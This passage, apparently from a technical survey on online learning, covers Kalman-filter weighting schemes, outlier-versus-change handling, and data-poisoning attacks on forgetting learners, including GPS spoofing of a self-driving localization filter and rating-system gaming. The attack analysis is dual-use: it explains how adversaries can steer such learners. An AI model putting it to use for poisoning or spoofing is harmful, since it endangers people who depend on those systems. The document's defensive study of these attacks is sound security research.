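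The 2025 results for HiLoFi are consistent with this. On bandit problems with drifting data, it performed best and needed the least computation among the methods compared. On stationary optimization problems, where the learner searches for the best input to an unknown function, it matched methods that use replay. In the same paper, a single low-rank covariance for the whole network did worse than treating the last layer separately. The evidence from classification is similar, since the last-layer filter of Titsias and colleagues at least matched replay on the CLOC photographs.

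For an ordinary forecasting task, the first step is to tune a constant learning rate on the one-step-ahead loss, and the second is to try replay buffers of several sizes. The next is a filter on the last layer, which takes little compute when there are few outputs and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. LO-FI or HiLoFi for the whole network is worth trying when only a few hundred observations arrive between changes or when decisions depend on the predicted uncertainty. If the learner adapts more slowly after each successive change of similar size, it has probably lost plasticity. Soft resets address that directly, whereas a higher learning rate may not.

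## Weighting single observations by age, relevance and surprise

Covariance inflation controls how much past data count, but it treats every new observation alike. Some observations should count more than others. A fraud report may arrive weeks after the purchase, a borderline order may be more informative for a fraud model than an obvious one, and an extreme reading may come from a broken sensor. A filter can weight each observation separately, but the result depends on where in the update the weight is applied.

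### Multiplying the gain

The system that *FraudFox* describes runs at Amazon, where it blends the fraud scores of several risk-assessment modules. An extended Kalman filter with a logistic model learns how much to rely on each module, and updates when Amazon finds out whether an order was fraudulent. Its developers, Matthew Butler, Yi Fan and Christos Faloutsos, consider state noise hard to estimate and hard to reduce to one number, so they multiply the gain by a weight a instead. This weight depends on how long ago the customer placed the order. The estimate then moves by aK times the innovation, and the covariance changes from P to

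**P + a(a − 2)KHP,**

where H is the slope of the model's prediction, or 1 in the scalar example. The formula follows in three steps:

1. After the update, the estimate's error is (1 − aKH) times the old error, plus aK times the random error in the observation.
2. These two errors are independent, so the new variance is (1 − aKH)²P + a²K²r.
3. Inserting the Kalman gain, K = PH/(H²P + r), reduces this to the formula above.

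With a = 1 this is the ordinary update. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos say that if a is above 2, the covariance grows, so the filter forgets. The table gives a test of this claim with P = r = H = 1, so K = 0.5.

| Weight a | Share of the innovation that the estimate moves | Variance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (observation ignored) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
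| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

At a = 2 the estimate equals the observation and retains no earlier evidence. At a = 3 it overshoots the observation by half the innovation, and the filter computes a variance of 2.5 for the new estimate. Ignoring the observation would have left the variance at 1.

The covariance is therefore a poor sign of forgetting here. Any a above 1 gives the past less weight than the ordinary update does, so forgetting starts at a = 1, not a = 2. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos also prove that their covariance is never smaller than the ordinary one, but this also holds for a = 0.5, where the filter learns less from the new observation. They note in the appendix that a = 1 always gives the lowest variance.

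Inflating P to 4 before the update also gives the new observation more weight. The gain and the updated variance are then both 0.8, and the estimate moves 80% of the way to the observation. The gain of an inflated scalar filter stays below 1 however large P becomes, so the estimate doesn't overshoot.

Overshooting is less likely in a filter that has already seen many observations, because K is small. In the running example, P is 0.105 before the update and K is 0.095. With a = 3, the newest reading gets a weight of 0.285 and the variance rises to 0.135, so under the model's assumptions the update again gives a larger expected error than skipping the reading. A step this large makes sense only if the truth moves faster than the model assumes, and inflation builds that faster movement into the model directly.

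A constant a can't replace state noise either. Suppose a scalar filter with r = 1 and no state noise uses the same a for every reading:

- With a = 1.5, the gain falls like 2/t instead of 1/t. After 10,000 readings the newest one has a weight of 0.0002, so the learner has almost stopped adapting.
- With a = 2, the covariance stays at its starting value forever, and this value sets the memory length. Starting at 0.05 gives a gain of 0.095, as in the running example, but starting at 1 makes the filter copy every reading.
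- With a = 3 and a starting covariance of 1, the covariance rises to 2.5, 7.9 and 29 over three readings. From then on, each update roughly doubles the size of the error.

The two objections to state noise also apply to the weight, because someone has to choose it and it is a single number that scales the gain for every module at once. A wrong q also does less harm than the first objection suggests, because the error variance is fairly flat near the best value. A matrix Q with a separate entry for each module would answer the second objection. A filter could also use both the weight and state noise, since the derivation in *FraudFox* includes state noise until the last step, which sets it to zero.

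### Age and relevance

If the filter uses a forgetting factor λ, the weighting by age can be exact. An observation that is k steps old has weight λ^k in the discounted sum of squared errors, and this weight is never above 1. If an outcome arrives k steps late, the filter should therefore give it that weight on arrival by replacing r with r/λ^k. In the running example, with λ = 0.905, an outcome gets 37 percent of the normal weight if it is ten steps late and 14 percent if it is twenty steps late.

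Relevance is a different reason to weight an observation. Fraudsters test a system to find out which orders it lets through, then place orders that just escape investigation. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos therefore give an order the weight

**β · exp(−αD),**

where D is its distance from the boundary between orders that Amazon passes and orders that it investigates. With α = 10, an order at a distance of 0.05 gets 61 percent of the full weight β, and one at 0.3 gets 5 percent.

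The boundary comes from comparing the expected profit of passing an order with that of investigating it. As a made-up example, suppose an investigation costs $5, investigating an honest customer costs another $10 in lost goodwill, the profit margin is 10 percent, and a missed fraud costs 90 percent of the price. The system should then pass a $50 order if its probability of fraud is below 33 percent, but a $500 order only if it is below 13 percent.

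The distance D depends on the order's score and price, which are known before the outcome, so the weight doesn't favor one outcome over the other. If the logistic model is correct everywhere, this weighting only discards useful evidence. But if the model is wrong somewhere, the weighting makes it most accurate near the boundary, where a small error can change the decision.

A weight can enter the update in several ways, whatever the reason for it. The table compares three that give the newest reading 80 percent of the total weight, again with P = r = 1.

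| Method | Assumption | Computed variance | Gain on the next reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the gain by 1.6 | The truth has not moved, and the step is larger than ideal | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Inflate P from 1 to 4 | The truth has probably moved | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Divide r by 4 | This reading is four times as precise as usual | 0.20 | 0.17 |

All three move the estimate by the same amount but have different effects afterward. If the reading was no more precise than usual, dividing r by 4 makes the filter overconfident, because it computes an error variance of 0.20 when the real one is 0.68. A relevance weight that divides r should therefore stay at or below 1 unless the operator corrects the covariance separately. If the extra weight is meant to account for drift, inflating the covariance is the right choice.

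The published evidence for FraudFox is thin. A chart from production shows lower fraud losses with the system than without it, but the paper gives no figures, and the chart doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of blending the scores at all. The other test uses two synthetic sources of fraud scores, one nearly perfect and one nearly random, which swap quality at step 30. The loss of a model that never updates stays high. The ordinary filter eventually recovers, and the version with forgetting recovers faster. Neither test includes a filter with state noise, so they don't show whether the gain weight is better than the method it replaces.

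Butler, Fan and Faloutsos search over a grid of values for α, β and the ratio of fraudulent to honest orders in the updates. They keep the models with the best combinations of fraud caught per investigation and number of investigations. This is a sensible way to choose weights that no theory determines, provided the models are compared on later orders than the ones used for training.

### Trusting surprising readings less

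An observation's surprise, the size of its innovation, can also determine its weight. The filters that set their own rate of forgetting learn faster after a large innovation. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, propose the reverse, for streams that contain faulty readings. Their weighted observation likelihood filter, WoLF, multiplies the log-likelihood of each observation by a weight W² between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian model this is the same as replacing r with r/W², so the filter treats a surprising reading as a noisy one. Their main choice of weight is

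**W² = 1 / (1 + u²/c²),**

where u is the innovation and c is a threshold that the operator sets. An innovation equal to c gets half the normal weight.

In the running example, an innovation of 10 is more than nine standard deviations from its expected value of zero. The ordinary filter still gives it a gain of 0.095 and moves the estimate by 0.95. With c = 2, W² is 1/26, the observation noise becomes 26, and the gain falls to 0.105/26.105, or 0.004, so the estimate moves by 0.04. The table shows how far the estimate moves for other innovations.

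| Innovation | Ordinary filter | WoLF with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.004 |

No single reading can move this estimate by more than 0.1. The movement is largest for an innovation of about 2.1 and shrinks toward zero for larger ones. A reading with a small weight also hardly reduces the covariance, so the next ordinary reading gets a slightly higher gain.

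Duran-Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, to compare the filter's distribution over the parameters after a clean reading with the one after a corrupted reading. For the ordinary Kalman filter, the divergence grows without limit as the corrupted reading moves away from the clean one. For WoLF, it stays bounded if W is bounded and W² times the size of the reading is also bounded. The weight above meets this condition because W² falls like 1/u², faster than the reading grows.

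In the running example, suppose the clean reading would have matched the prediction exactly. A corrupted reading off by 10 gives the ordinary filter a divergence of 4.8, and one off by 100 gives 476. With c = 2, the divergence never exceeds about 0.05. The theorem limits the influence of a single bad reading, so an adversary who supplies many moderate ones can still move the estimate a long way.

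A lower threshold protects better against outliers but discards more evidence from clean data. If the readings follow the model exactly, a threshold of c = 2 discards about 17 percent of their evidence on average, and c = 4 discards about 6 percent.

Another version of WoLF gives a reading full weight if its innovation is below a limit and no weight otherwise. It wastes less evidence on clean data than a smooth weight with a low threshold. But a filter with a wrong estimate may reject every correct reading.

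### How WoLF did in tests

Duran-Martin and colleagues compared WoLF with ordinary filters and with robust filters that repeat their calculations several times for each observation. In a tracking test, they simulated 500 runs of 1,000 steps in which an object moved across a plane. Some runs had observation errors with very heavy tails. In others, 5 percent of the readings were centered on twice the object's true position. WoLF tracked the object well in both cases. Of the two other robust filters, one failed in both cases and the other failed with heavy-tailed errors. WoLF took about as long as the ordinary Kalman filter, whereas the other robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long.

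A second test trained small neural networks on nine regression data sets after replacing 10 percent of the outcomes with random numbers between −50 and 50. Only the two versions of WoLF had both a lower median error and a shorter running time than online gradient descent. In a third test, which used a 100-variable model of the atmosphere with occasional faulty readings of 100, weighted ensemble filters were less sensitive to the choice of threshold than a filter that clips large innovations.

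These results support the use of WoLF when readings are faulty and the underlying process behaves as the model assumes. They provide little evidence about its behavior when that process changes abruptly. The neural-network test had shuffled rows and no state noise, so the data didn't drift. Duran-Martin and colleagues note that WoLF isn't robust to sudden shocks to the true state. WoLF also assumes that r and the state noise are known.

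In one test in Duran-Martin's thesis, the outcomes again came from a quadratic curve whose coefficients jump, but now with heavy-tailed errors. He combined WoLF (c = 4) with a changepoint method that resets to the prior. Without the weights, the method treated outliers as changes and kept resetting. With them, it reset less often, still adapted soon after the real changes, and had the lowest error of the three methods he compared over 30 runs.

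His test on the Dow Jones index shows that WoLF can't distinguish errors from real extreme returns. The data contain two erroneous returns, at the start of 2021 and of 2023, which distort an ordinary moving average but have almost no effect on WoLF. With the threshold of 0.05 used in the test, however, a daily return of 5 percent gets only half the normal weight. The index fell by almost 13 percent on March 16, 2020, and by the formula that day's return gets about an eighth of the normal weight.

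### Outlier or change

A surprising reading may be an outlier, after which the stream continues as before, or the start of a change. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2020), in *Innovative And Additive Outlier Robust Kalman Filtering With A Robust Particle Filter*, explain that the two affect the next observation similarly but later observations very differently. Filters built to ignore outliers therefore follow a real change even more slowly than the ordinary Kalman filter.

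The next table gives the error that remains in the running example after the true value jumps by 10, calculated from the recursions without random errors in the readings.

| Readings since the jump | Ordinary filter | WoLF with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

After a jump of 10, WoLF needs about 41 readings to halve the error, and the ordinary filter needs 7. After a jump of 3, WoLF needs 13 and the ordinary filter still needs 7. The version that rejects all readings more than three standard deviations of the observation noise from its estimate never recovers from the jump of 10, because every new reading is about ten standard deviations away. If the limit also grows with the filter's uncertainty, the filter starts accepting them again, but only after several hundred readings.

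Whether WoLF helps depends on how common outliers are relative to real jumps. A single reading that is off by 10 adds about 5 to the ordinary filter's total squared error and almost nothing to WoLF's. A real jump of 10 adds about 550 to the ordinary filter's total and about 3,000 to WoLF's. Isolated outliers therefore have to be about 500 times as common as jumps of the same size before WoLF has the lower total error. A faulty sensor on a stable process can easily produce that ratio. In fraud detection, the first cases of a new trick are frauds that the model scored low, so a rule that discounts surprising outcomes would learn least from these cases, which matter most.

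### Waiting for more readings

Later readings distinguish a change from an outlier, often quickly. Suppose the innovation in the running example is 3. If the next reading is also 3 above the old estimate, the odds of a change rather than an outlier rise by a factor of about 44. If it is back at the old estimate, they fall by a factor of about 13. After an innovation of 1, a second reading 1 above the old estimate raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2, but mistaking a change for an outlier, or the reverse, then does little harm.

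Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, applies this idea by running two filters side by side. One reduces the effect of outliers by limiting how far a single reading can move the estimate, while the other follows the readings closely to track changes. The hybrid normally returns the first filter's estimate. If at least four of the last five innovations exceed a limit that only 1 percent of innovations should exceed, it replaces the last five estimates with the second filter's and continues from there.

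Ruckdeschel tested the filters on a simulated random walk with q = r = 1. He added three large outliers to some versions, and a temporary trend and a shift in level to others. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Simulated data | Kalman filter | Ignores outliers | Follows changes | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers or changes | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.08 |
| Outliers only | 15.25 | 0.91 | 30.38 | 1.16 |
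| Changes only | 1.04 | 6.54 | 0.83 | 1.36 |
| Both | 17.00 | 12.89 | 30.52 | 7.78 |

Each specialized filter does very badly on the kind of surprise it wasn't built for. The hybrid does fairly well on either kind alone, but nearly doubles the error when there are no surprises. Its error of 7.78 in the last row comes mostly from one outlier during the trend, just after the hybrid had switched to following the readings. Without that outlier, its error is 1.31, the lowest of all the filters. A filter based on repeated medians, which doesn't need the switch, had an error of 1.53 with the outlier included.

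The comparison uses a single short simulated series. At these settings the Kalman filter has a gain of 0.62, so it forgets within a few readings and recovers quickly from changes. With a longer memory it would follow changes less well. The hybrid's estimates become final only after five more readings, so a learner that has to forecast immediately benefits less than the table suggests. *Robust Kalman tracking and smoothing with propagating and non-propagating outliers* (2012) reports the same pattern for a state with two components. The filter that follows changes tracked a shift almost immediately, and the one that ignores outliers was unaffected by the spikes that disturbed the Kalman filter.

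In the running example, restarting after several surprising readings works much better than downweighting them indefinitely. Suppose a learner uses WoLF and restarts from the average of the last five readings whenever the hybrid's condition holds. A jump of 10 triggers the restart after four readings. The average still includes one reading from before the jump, so the new estimate is about 2 too low. The jump adds about 420 to the total squared error, compared with 550 for the ordinary filter, and an isolated outlier still adds almost nothing. The rule is less reliable for medium-sized changes. After a jump of 3, only about 60 percent of the innovations exceed the limit at first, so the restart may come late or not at all.

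### Keeping both explanations

A learner can also keep both explanations open. After an innovation of 10, the true value is probably either close to the old estimate or about 10 away from it. Fisch and colleagues point out that a filter with one mean and one variance can't represent both possibilities, and that earlier robust filters return a single-peaked distribution after an anomaly. If the two explanations are equally likely, the mean is about 5 away from both likely values.

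Their method, CE-BASS, keeps a set of candidate histories. Each one assumes, for every step, that the reading was an outlier, that the state jumped, or that neither happened, and how large the anomaly was. Given these assumptions, an ordinary Kalman filter computes the estimate. Each new observation sets off three steps:

1. Extend every candidate history with several possible explanations of the new observation, including one in which nothing unusual happened.
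2. Weight the extended histories by how well they explain the observation.
3. Keep a fixed number of them and run the Kalman update for each.

The method uses the observation to choose which anomaly sizes to consider, because sizes drawn at random beforehand would rarely include one large enough to explain an extreme reading. It can also revise its explanation of earlier steps, which helps when a change isn't visible at first. For example, when the slope of a trend changes, the readings move away from the forecast only gradually. Changepoint methods that track the time since the last change also keep several hypotheses, but the standard version has no separate one for an outlier.

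Keeping several hypotheses doesn't by itself protect against outliers. In *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026) study a learner that keeps a library of past regimes and their parameters, and can return to an old regime or create a new one. They prove that a single outlier can create a false regime even if the parameter updates use WoLF's weights. A new regime starts with a broad prior, so an extreme reading is more probable under it than under any established regime. The more extreme the reading, the more strongly it favors a new regime.

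Their remedy is to decide on the regime for a batch of B readings at a time, using the combined weighted evidence of the whole batch, so one extreme reading can't force a switch. A larger batch tolerates longer bursts of bad readings but detects real changes later, and they conclude that robustness inevitably brings a delay. On order-book data from financial markets, hourly electricity demand and a simulated system, the method reduced the one-step-ahead error by up to 67 percent compared with other online Bayesian methods. The library of regimes probably contributed to this largest improvement where old conditions returned.

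An operator can estimate from past data whether large surprises are more often outliers or the start of a change. For each past innovation beyond three standard deviations, the next five readings are enough to check. If they return to the old level, the reading was an outlier, and if they stay near the new one, it was the start of a change. If almost all were outliers, WoLF alone is a good choice and needs only one extra setting. If more than a small share were changes, the learner should wait a few readings before deciding, or keep both hypotheses. If outliers hardly ever occur, the ordinary filter with a well-chosen q is simpler and adapts faster.

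## When an adversary supplies the recent observations

Waiting for several surprising readings before restarting a filter works because a faulty sensor rarely makes the same error five times in a row, but an adversary can easily do so. Security researchers use the term poisoning for supplying observations chosen to push a learner toward a wrong model. A learner that forgets gives most of its weight to the latest readings, so an adversary who supplies them has a large influence on the model.

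### The weight of ten hostile readings

In the running example, the newest reading has a weight of K = 0.095, so ten consecutive hostile readings have a combined weight of 1 − (1 − K)^10, or 63 percent. A learner that has averaged 1,000 honest readings without forgetting gives the same ten readings a combined weight of 10/1,010, about 1 percent. If each hostile reading is 5 above the truth, the filter's estimate rises by 3.2 and the averaging learner's by 0.05.

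Forgetting also removes the influence of the ten hostile readings once the attack stops. The table, calculated from the weights, shows their remaining share of the total weight.

| Honest readings since the attack | Forgetting filter | Averaging learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 23% | 0.98% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 0.97% |
| 42 | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.50% |

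After about 42 honest readings, the hostile readings bias the filter's estimate less than the averaging learner's, but most of the added error has accumulated by then. If the hostile readings are 1 above the truth, they add about 3.7 to the filter's total squared error and only 0.1 to the averaging learner's. The order reverses if the ten hostile readings are the first that either learner sees. In that case, they add 3.8 to the filter's squared error after the attack ends and 9.5 to the averaging learner's, because the averaging learner never discounts early readings.

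### How far an attacker can drag a mean

Kloft and Laskov (2010) prove limits on this kind of attack in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their learner is an anomaly detector for computer security. It keeps the mean of past data, accepts a new point as normal if the point lies within a fixed distance (the radius) of the mean, and raises an alarm otherwise. It trains only on accepted points. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point that now lies outside the radius, so it must drag the mean toward that point. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add data but not change existing data.

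Without forgetting, the limit follows in three steps:

1. The detector accepts a hostile point only if it is at most one radius from the current mean.
2. After n honest points, the i-th hostile point has a weight of 1/(n + i), so it moves the mean by at most 1/(n + i) radii.
3. Adding up these movements gives at most **ln(1 + i/n)** radii after i hostile points.

With a fixed memory of n points, each accepted point has a weight of 1/n, and i hostile points can move the mean by i/n radii. For n = 100, moving the mean 5 radii takes at least 14,700 hostile points without forgetting and only 500 with a fixed memory. Kloft and Laskov's simplest update with a fixed memory moves the mean by 1/n of its distance to the new point, which is the Kalman update with a constant gain of 1/n. With the running example's gain of 0.095, 53 hostile readings are enough for the same shift.

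The two formulas differ much less for small shifts. With n = 100, moving the mean by 0.1 radii takes 10.5 hostile points without forgetting and 10 with a fixed memory. The averaging learner's main protection is its growing n. After 10,000 honest points, the same shift takes about 1,050 hostile points, while the learner with a fixed memory of 100 still needs 10.

Kloft and Laskov also examine which old point the detector should drop. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average as the simple update, and dropping the oldest is no safer. They expected better results from dropping the stored point nearest to the new one, which keeps the memory diverse. In simulations with 100 stored points and 2 to 100 dimensions, the attack still advanced in proportion to the number of hostile points, and it advanced faster with more dimensions.

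### An attacker with a share of the stream

Usually an attacker controls only some of the incoming data. Let ν be the attacker's share and Δ the current shift of the mean, in radii. A hostile point moves the mean outward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, at the original center and so pulls the mean back by Δ/n. Weighting the two by their frequencies gives the expected shift after the next point,

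Δ + [ν − (1 − ν)Δ] / n.

The shift stops growing when the bracket is zero, which happens at

**Δ = ν/(1 − ν).**

The memory length n divides the whole bracket, so it does not change where the bracket reaches zero. It affects only the speed, because each reading closes a fraction (1 − ν)/n of the remaining gap. The next table gives the ceiling and the number of readings, honest and hostile combined, needed to get 90 percent of the way to it.

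| Attacker's share | Ceiling, in radii | Readings, memory 10.5 | Readings, memory 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 24 | 2,420 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 26 | 2,560 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 29 | 2,880 |
| 50% | 1 | 47 | 4,600 |

A learner that never forgets approaches the same ceiling. If an attacker starts supplying 10 percent of the readings after 1,000 honest ones, the learner's estimate takes about 11,900 further readings to get 90 percent of the way there. A long memory therefore gives more time to notice the attack but doesn't reduce the final shift.

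The proof assumes that the learner starts from clean data, that honest data do not drift, that hostile points arrive at random among the honest ones, and that the detector's radius stays fixed. The first version of the theorem also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, however far the mean has moved.

The assumption that an attacker's readings arrive at random matters most for a learner that forgets. Under that assumption, an attacker who controls 1 percent of the stream can move the mean by at most 0.01 radii, but an attacker can also save up ten readings and send them together. A longer memory limits the damage from such a burst, which can move the mean by up to 0.95 radii when the memory is 10.5 readings but only 0.01 when it is 1,000.

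When the honest data drift, lengthening the memory as a defence makes the model less accurate, even under attack. Suppose the honest center moves away from the attacker's target by 0.001 radii per reading and the attacker controls 10 percent of the stream. The hostile points always sit one radius beyond the current mean, so only the honest 90 percent correct the lag. By the same calculation as before, the total error settles at 0.22 radii with a memory of 100 and at 0.12 with a memory of 10.5. The hostile points contribute 0.11 in both cases, and the rest is lag.

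Kloft and Laskov then drop the assumption that the detector accepts all honest points. As the mean shifts, some honest points fall outside the radius and no longer pull the mean back, so the attack can speed up. They add a safeguard: if the share of honest points that trigger an alarm exceeds a limit α, the detector reloads an earlier safe state and stops updating. The ceiling becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). For an attacker who supplies 10 percent of the points and α = 0.5 percent, it rises from 0.111 to 0.117 radii.

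### The test on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 ordinary requests to web servers, recorded at a German research institute, and 69 attack requests of 20 kinds. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector held 250 points, dropping the one nearest to each new point. The attacker had to replace between 0 and 35 percent of the stored points before the detector accepted the attack request. The shift grew in proportion to the number of hostile points, at about half the rate the formula for a fixed memory predicts.

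They then calculated what share of the traffic an attacker would need. The harmful requests lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary, which gives critical shares of 5.5 to 15.2 percent. This agreed closely with a simulation for the kind with the highest critical share, in which the attack failed with 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded with 16 percent.

The formula therefore predicts the final shift well, at least for data that don't drift. The ceiling protects a system only if harmful behavior is far enough from normal behavior. Supplying 10 percent of the traffic would have been enough for five of the twenty kinds of attack. That is a lot of traffic on a busy public site, as Kloft and Laskov note, but it may be little on a small one.

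### Surprises that raise the gain

An attacker can't change the gain of a filter with constant inflation, but can change the gain of one that sets its own rate of forgetting. If such a filter treats larger errors from an attack as drift and raises its gain from 0.095 to 0.36, three hostile readings get 74 percent of the weight instead of 26 percent. The readings that raise the gain don't need to push the estimate in any direction, because the filter responds to squared errors. A changepoint filter can respond even more strongly. One of the rules described earlier resets after an innovation of 5, so a single reading can make the filter discard everything it has learned.

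Players have exploited this in rating systems. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) describes the problem in Glicko-2, a rating system derived from the one used in chess, and in the system of TopCoder, a programming-contest platform. Both systems estimate the "volatility" of each player's results and make later rating changes larger when it is high. A player can alternate between very strong and very weak performances to build up volatility, then play honestly and gain more rating points than they lost on purpose. Players discovered the exploit in TopCoder contests and in the mobile game Pokémon Go.

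Losing on purpose can raise a player's rating if large innovations increase the gain. Suppose, for example, that a player's true skill is 1 above the current rating, and the system raises its gain from 0.095 to 0.36 for the four games after any innovation of magnitude 4 or more. Five honest games raise the rating by 0.39 on average, while one deliberate loss with an innovation of −4, followed by four honest games, raises it by 0.77.

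Ebtekar and Liu's remedy is to let uncertainty grow between contests by an amount that doesn't depend on results. They prove that a better placing in any past contest then raises a player's current rating, if everyone else's ratings and relative placings stay the same. Their system also models performances with a heavy-tailed distribution, so a few extreme results have little effect. It predicts contest outcomes about as well as existing systems or better.

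A scalar Kalman filter with fixed q has the same property. Its weights are positive and don't depend on the outcomes, so a lower reading can never lead to a higher estimate. An adaptive filter gives up this guarantee to recover faster. When the people who supply the data benefit from the estimate, a fixed q or a rate that changes only with the calendar is safer.

### Low loss on poisoned data

The bounds on excess loss in earlier sections hold for any sequence of data, including one that an opponent has chosen. They do not protect against poisoning, because both the learner's loss and the comparator's are measured on the outcomes that the learner receives. If an attacker has altered those outcomes, a learner that reproduces the false values has a low loss.

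Suppose the true value stays at 0 and an attacker supplies 100 consecutive readings of 3. The table compares the error this attack causes in a fast and a slow filter, ignoring ordinary noise.

| Gain | Squared error against the readings received | Squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 50 | 770 |
| 0.01 | 390 | 150 |

The one-step-ahead loss strongly favors the fast filter, even though its true error is five times as large. A method that weights filters by their recent loss would therefore shift toward fast forgetting during the attack, and tuning on this stretch afterward would also favor fast forgetting. Keeping the raw forecasts in the pool, as MELO does, doesn't help either, because those forecasts also lose weight when they disagree with poisoned outcomes. The loss has to be computed on outcomes that somebody has checked.

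### An uncertain filter is easier to take over

An attacker can exploit a gain that is already high because the filter is uncertain. With a variance of 230, as in the earlier windup example, the next reading almost replaces the estimate of an unused weight. The usual outlier test gives little protection because it compares the innovation with the filter's own predicted error, which has also grown. With a limit of three predicted standard deviations, the largest accepted reading moves the weight by about 45. Capping the variance at 1 reduces this to 2.1, and a variance of 0.01 reduces it to 0.03. An attacker who can choose which features to send can look for one that honest users rarely produce, because its weight is likely to have a high variance. Capping the variance is therefore a security measure as well as a numerical one.

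Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found a related weakness in the filter that Baidu's Apollo self-driving system uses to locate a car. The filter receives positions from satellites (GPS) once a second and from a laser scanner (LiDAR) five times a second, combines them with motion-sensor data, and rejects readings that differ too much from its estimate. The attacker can broadcast false GPS signals but can't influence the other sensors. Engineers had generally expected combining sensors to protect against false GPS.

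Shen and colleagues searched for the worst possible GPS errors in ten-second windows of a four-minute recorded drive. In 76 percent of the windows, even these errors moved the estimated position by less than 0.9 meters, the smallest deviation that would take a car off a local road. In simulated data without sensor noise, the largest deviation was under 8 centimeters. But in 14 percent of the windows from the real drive, the deviation grew exponentially and exceeded two meters. The estimate had moved so far that the filter rejected the correct LiDAR positions as outliers, leaving only the false GPS signal to correct it.

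Shen and colleagues found that a takeover was most strongly associated with the filter's covariance at the start and the uncertainty that the LiDAR system reported, with odds ratios of 21 and 12. High values of either make the filter rely more on GPS. In tests on recorded data from six drives, an attack lasting up to two minutes could exploit periods when the filter relied more on GPS in at least 91 percent of attempts with the best settings for each drive, and in more than 80 percent with settings chosen in advance.

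An outlier test that compares readings with the filter's estimate works only while the estimate is accurate. Once the estimate is wrong, the test can reject honest readings, just as Kloft and Laskov's detector can reject legitimate web requests. It is safer to compare the sources directly with each other, or to raise an alarm when a normally reliable source repeatedly fails the outlier test.

### Early tests of attacks and defences

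Most systematic tests of online poisoning date from 2018 to 2023 and use small classifiers. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) trained a linear classifier by gradient descent on streams of 400 examples. The attacker knew the whole stream and could modify a limited number of examples. When only the final model mattered, the most damaging positions were near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and at the beginning if it fell quickly. The first result would be expected for a forgetting filter too, since it gives recent observations more weight.

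The learner with the fast-falling learning rate was also the most vulnerable overall, because its model depended heavily on a few early examples. So a learner that stops adapting can still be vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri recommend methods in which no model depends on a few points, such as averaging the model over the second half of the stream so far, but they didn't test this.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared four defences that filter examples before training:

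- A limit on the length of the feature vector was weak in every case. The number of hostile examples that an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.
- Having a trusted annotator label the examples helps under some conditions, but an attacker can still choose which examples to submit.
- A limit on the distance from the class average helped on three of the four data sets.
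- The slab filter, which limits this distance only along the line joining the two class averages, was the strongest.

For the last two, they computed the class averages from clean initial data that the attacker couldn't alter. They then ran three of the defences, without the annotator, on streams in which 10 percent of the examples were hostile, and counted errors on honest examples only. The error was usually lowest when the filter kept 70 or 90 percent of the honest examples. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones let in too many hostile examples.

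The attacker's effect also depended on the difficulty of the task. In a constructed problem with one feature, an attacker who adds one hostile example for every ten honest ones can cause errors on at most 10 percent of the honest examples. In another problem, where each honest example gives information about only one of 10,000 features, the same attacker has a more than 99 percent chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. A learner is more vulnerable when it learns slowly from honest data, as it does just after a real change, when it has seen few examples of the new conditions.

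None of these streams drifted. A filter built on class averages from the start of a stream would reject more and more honest data as the averages moved, and rebuilding it from recent data would give the attacker influence over the filter too. The results support filtering out some of the data, but they don't measure how much filtering harms a learner that needs to adapt.

Keeping the data distribution secret from an attacker helps little. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) considers an attacker who has to estimate the distribution from examples. If the data come from a finite set, this attacker's disadvantage compared with one who knows the distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples observed.

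Updating on one observation at a time makes a learner easier to attack. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analyze an attacker who alters labels and is penalized more for larger alterations. When the penalty is set so that a linear learner with very large batches ends up halfway between the truth and the attacker's target, their formula puts a learner with batches of ten 55 percent of the way to the target, and one that updates on single observations 75 percent of the way. With large batches, accuracy collapses once the learner passes the halfway point, rather than declining gradually as attacks get stronger. An operator who monitors only accuracy may therefore get little warning.

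### Drift detectors and models that adapt without labels

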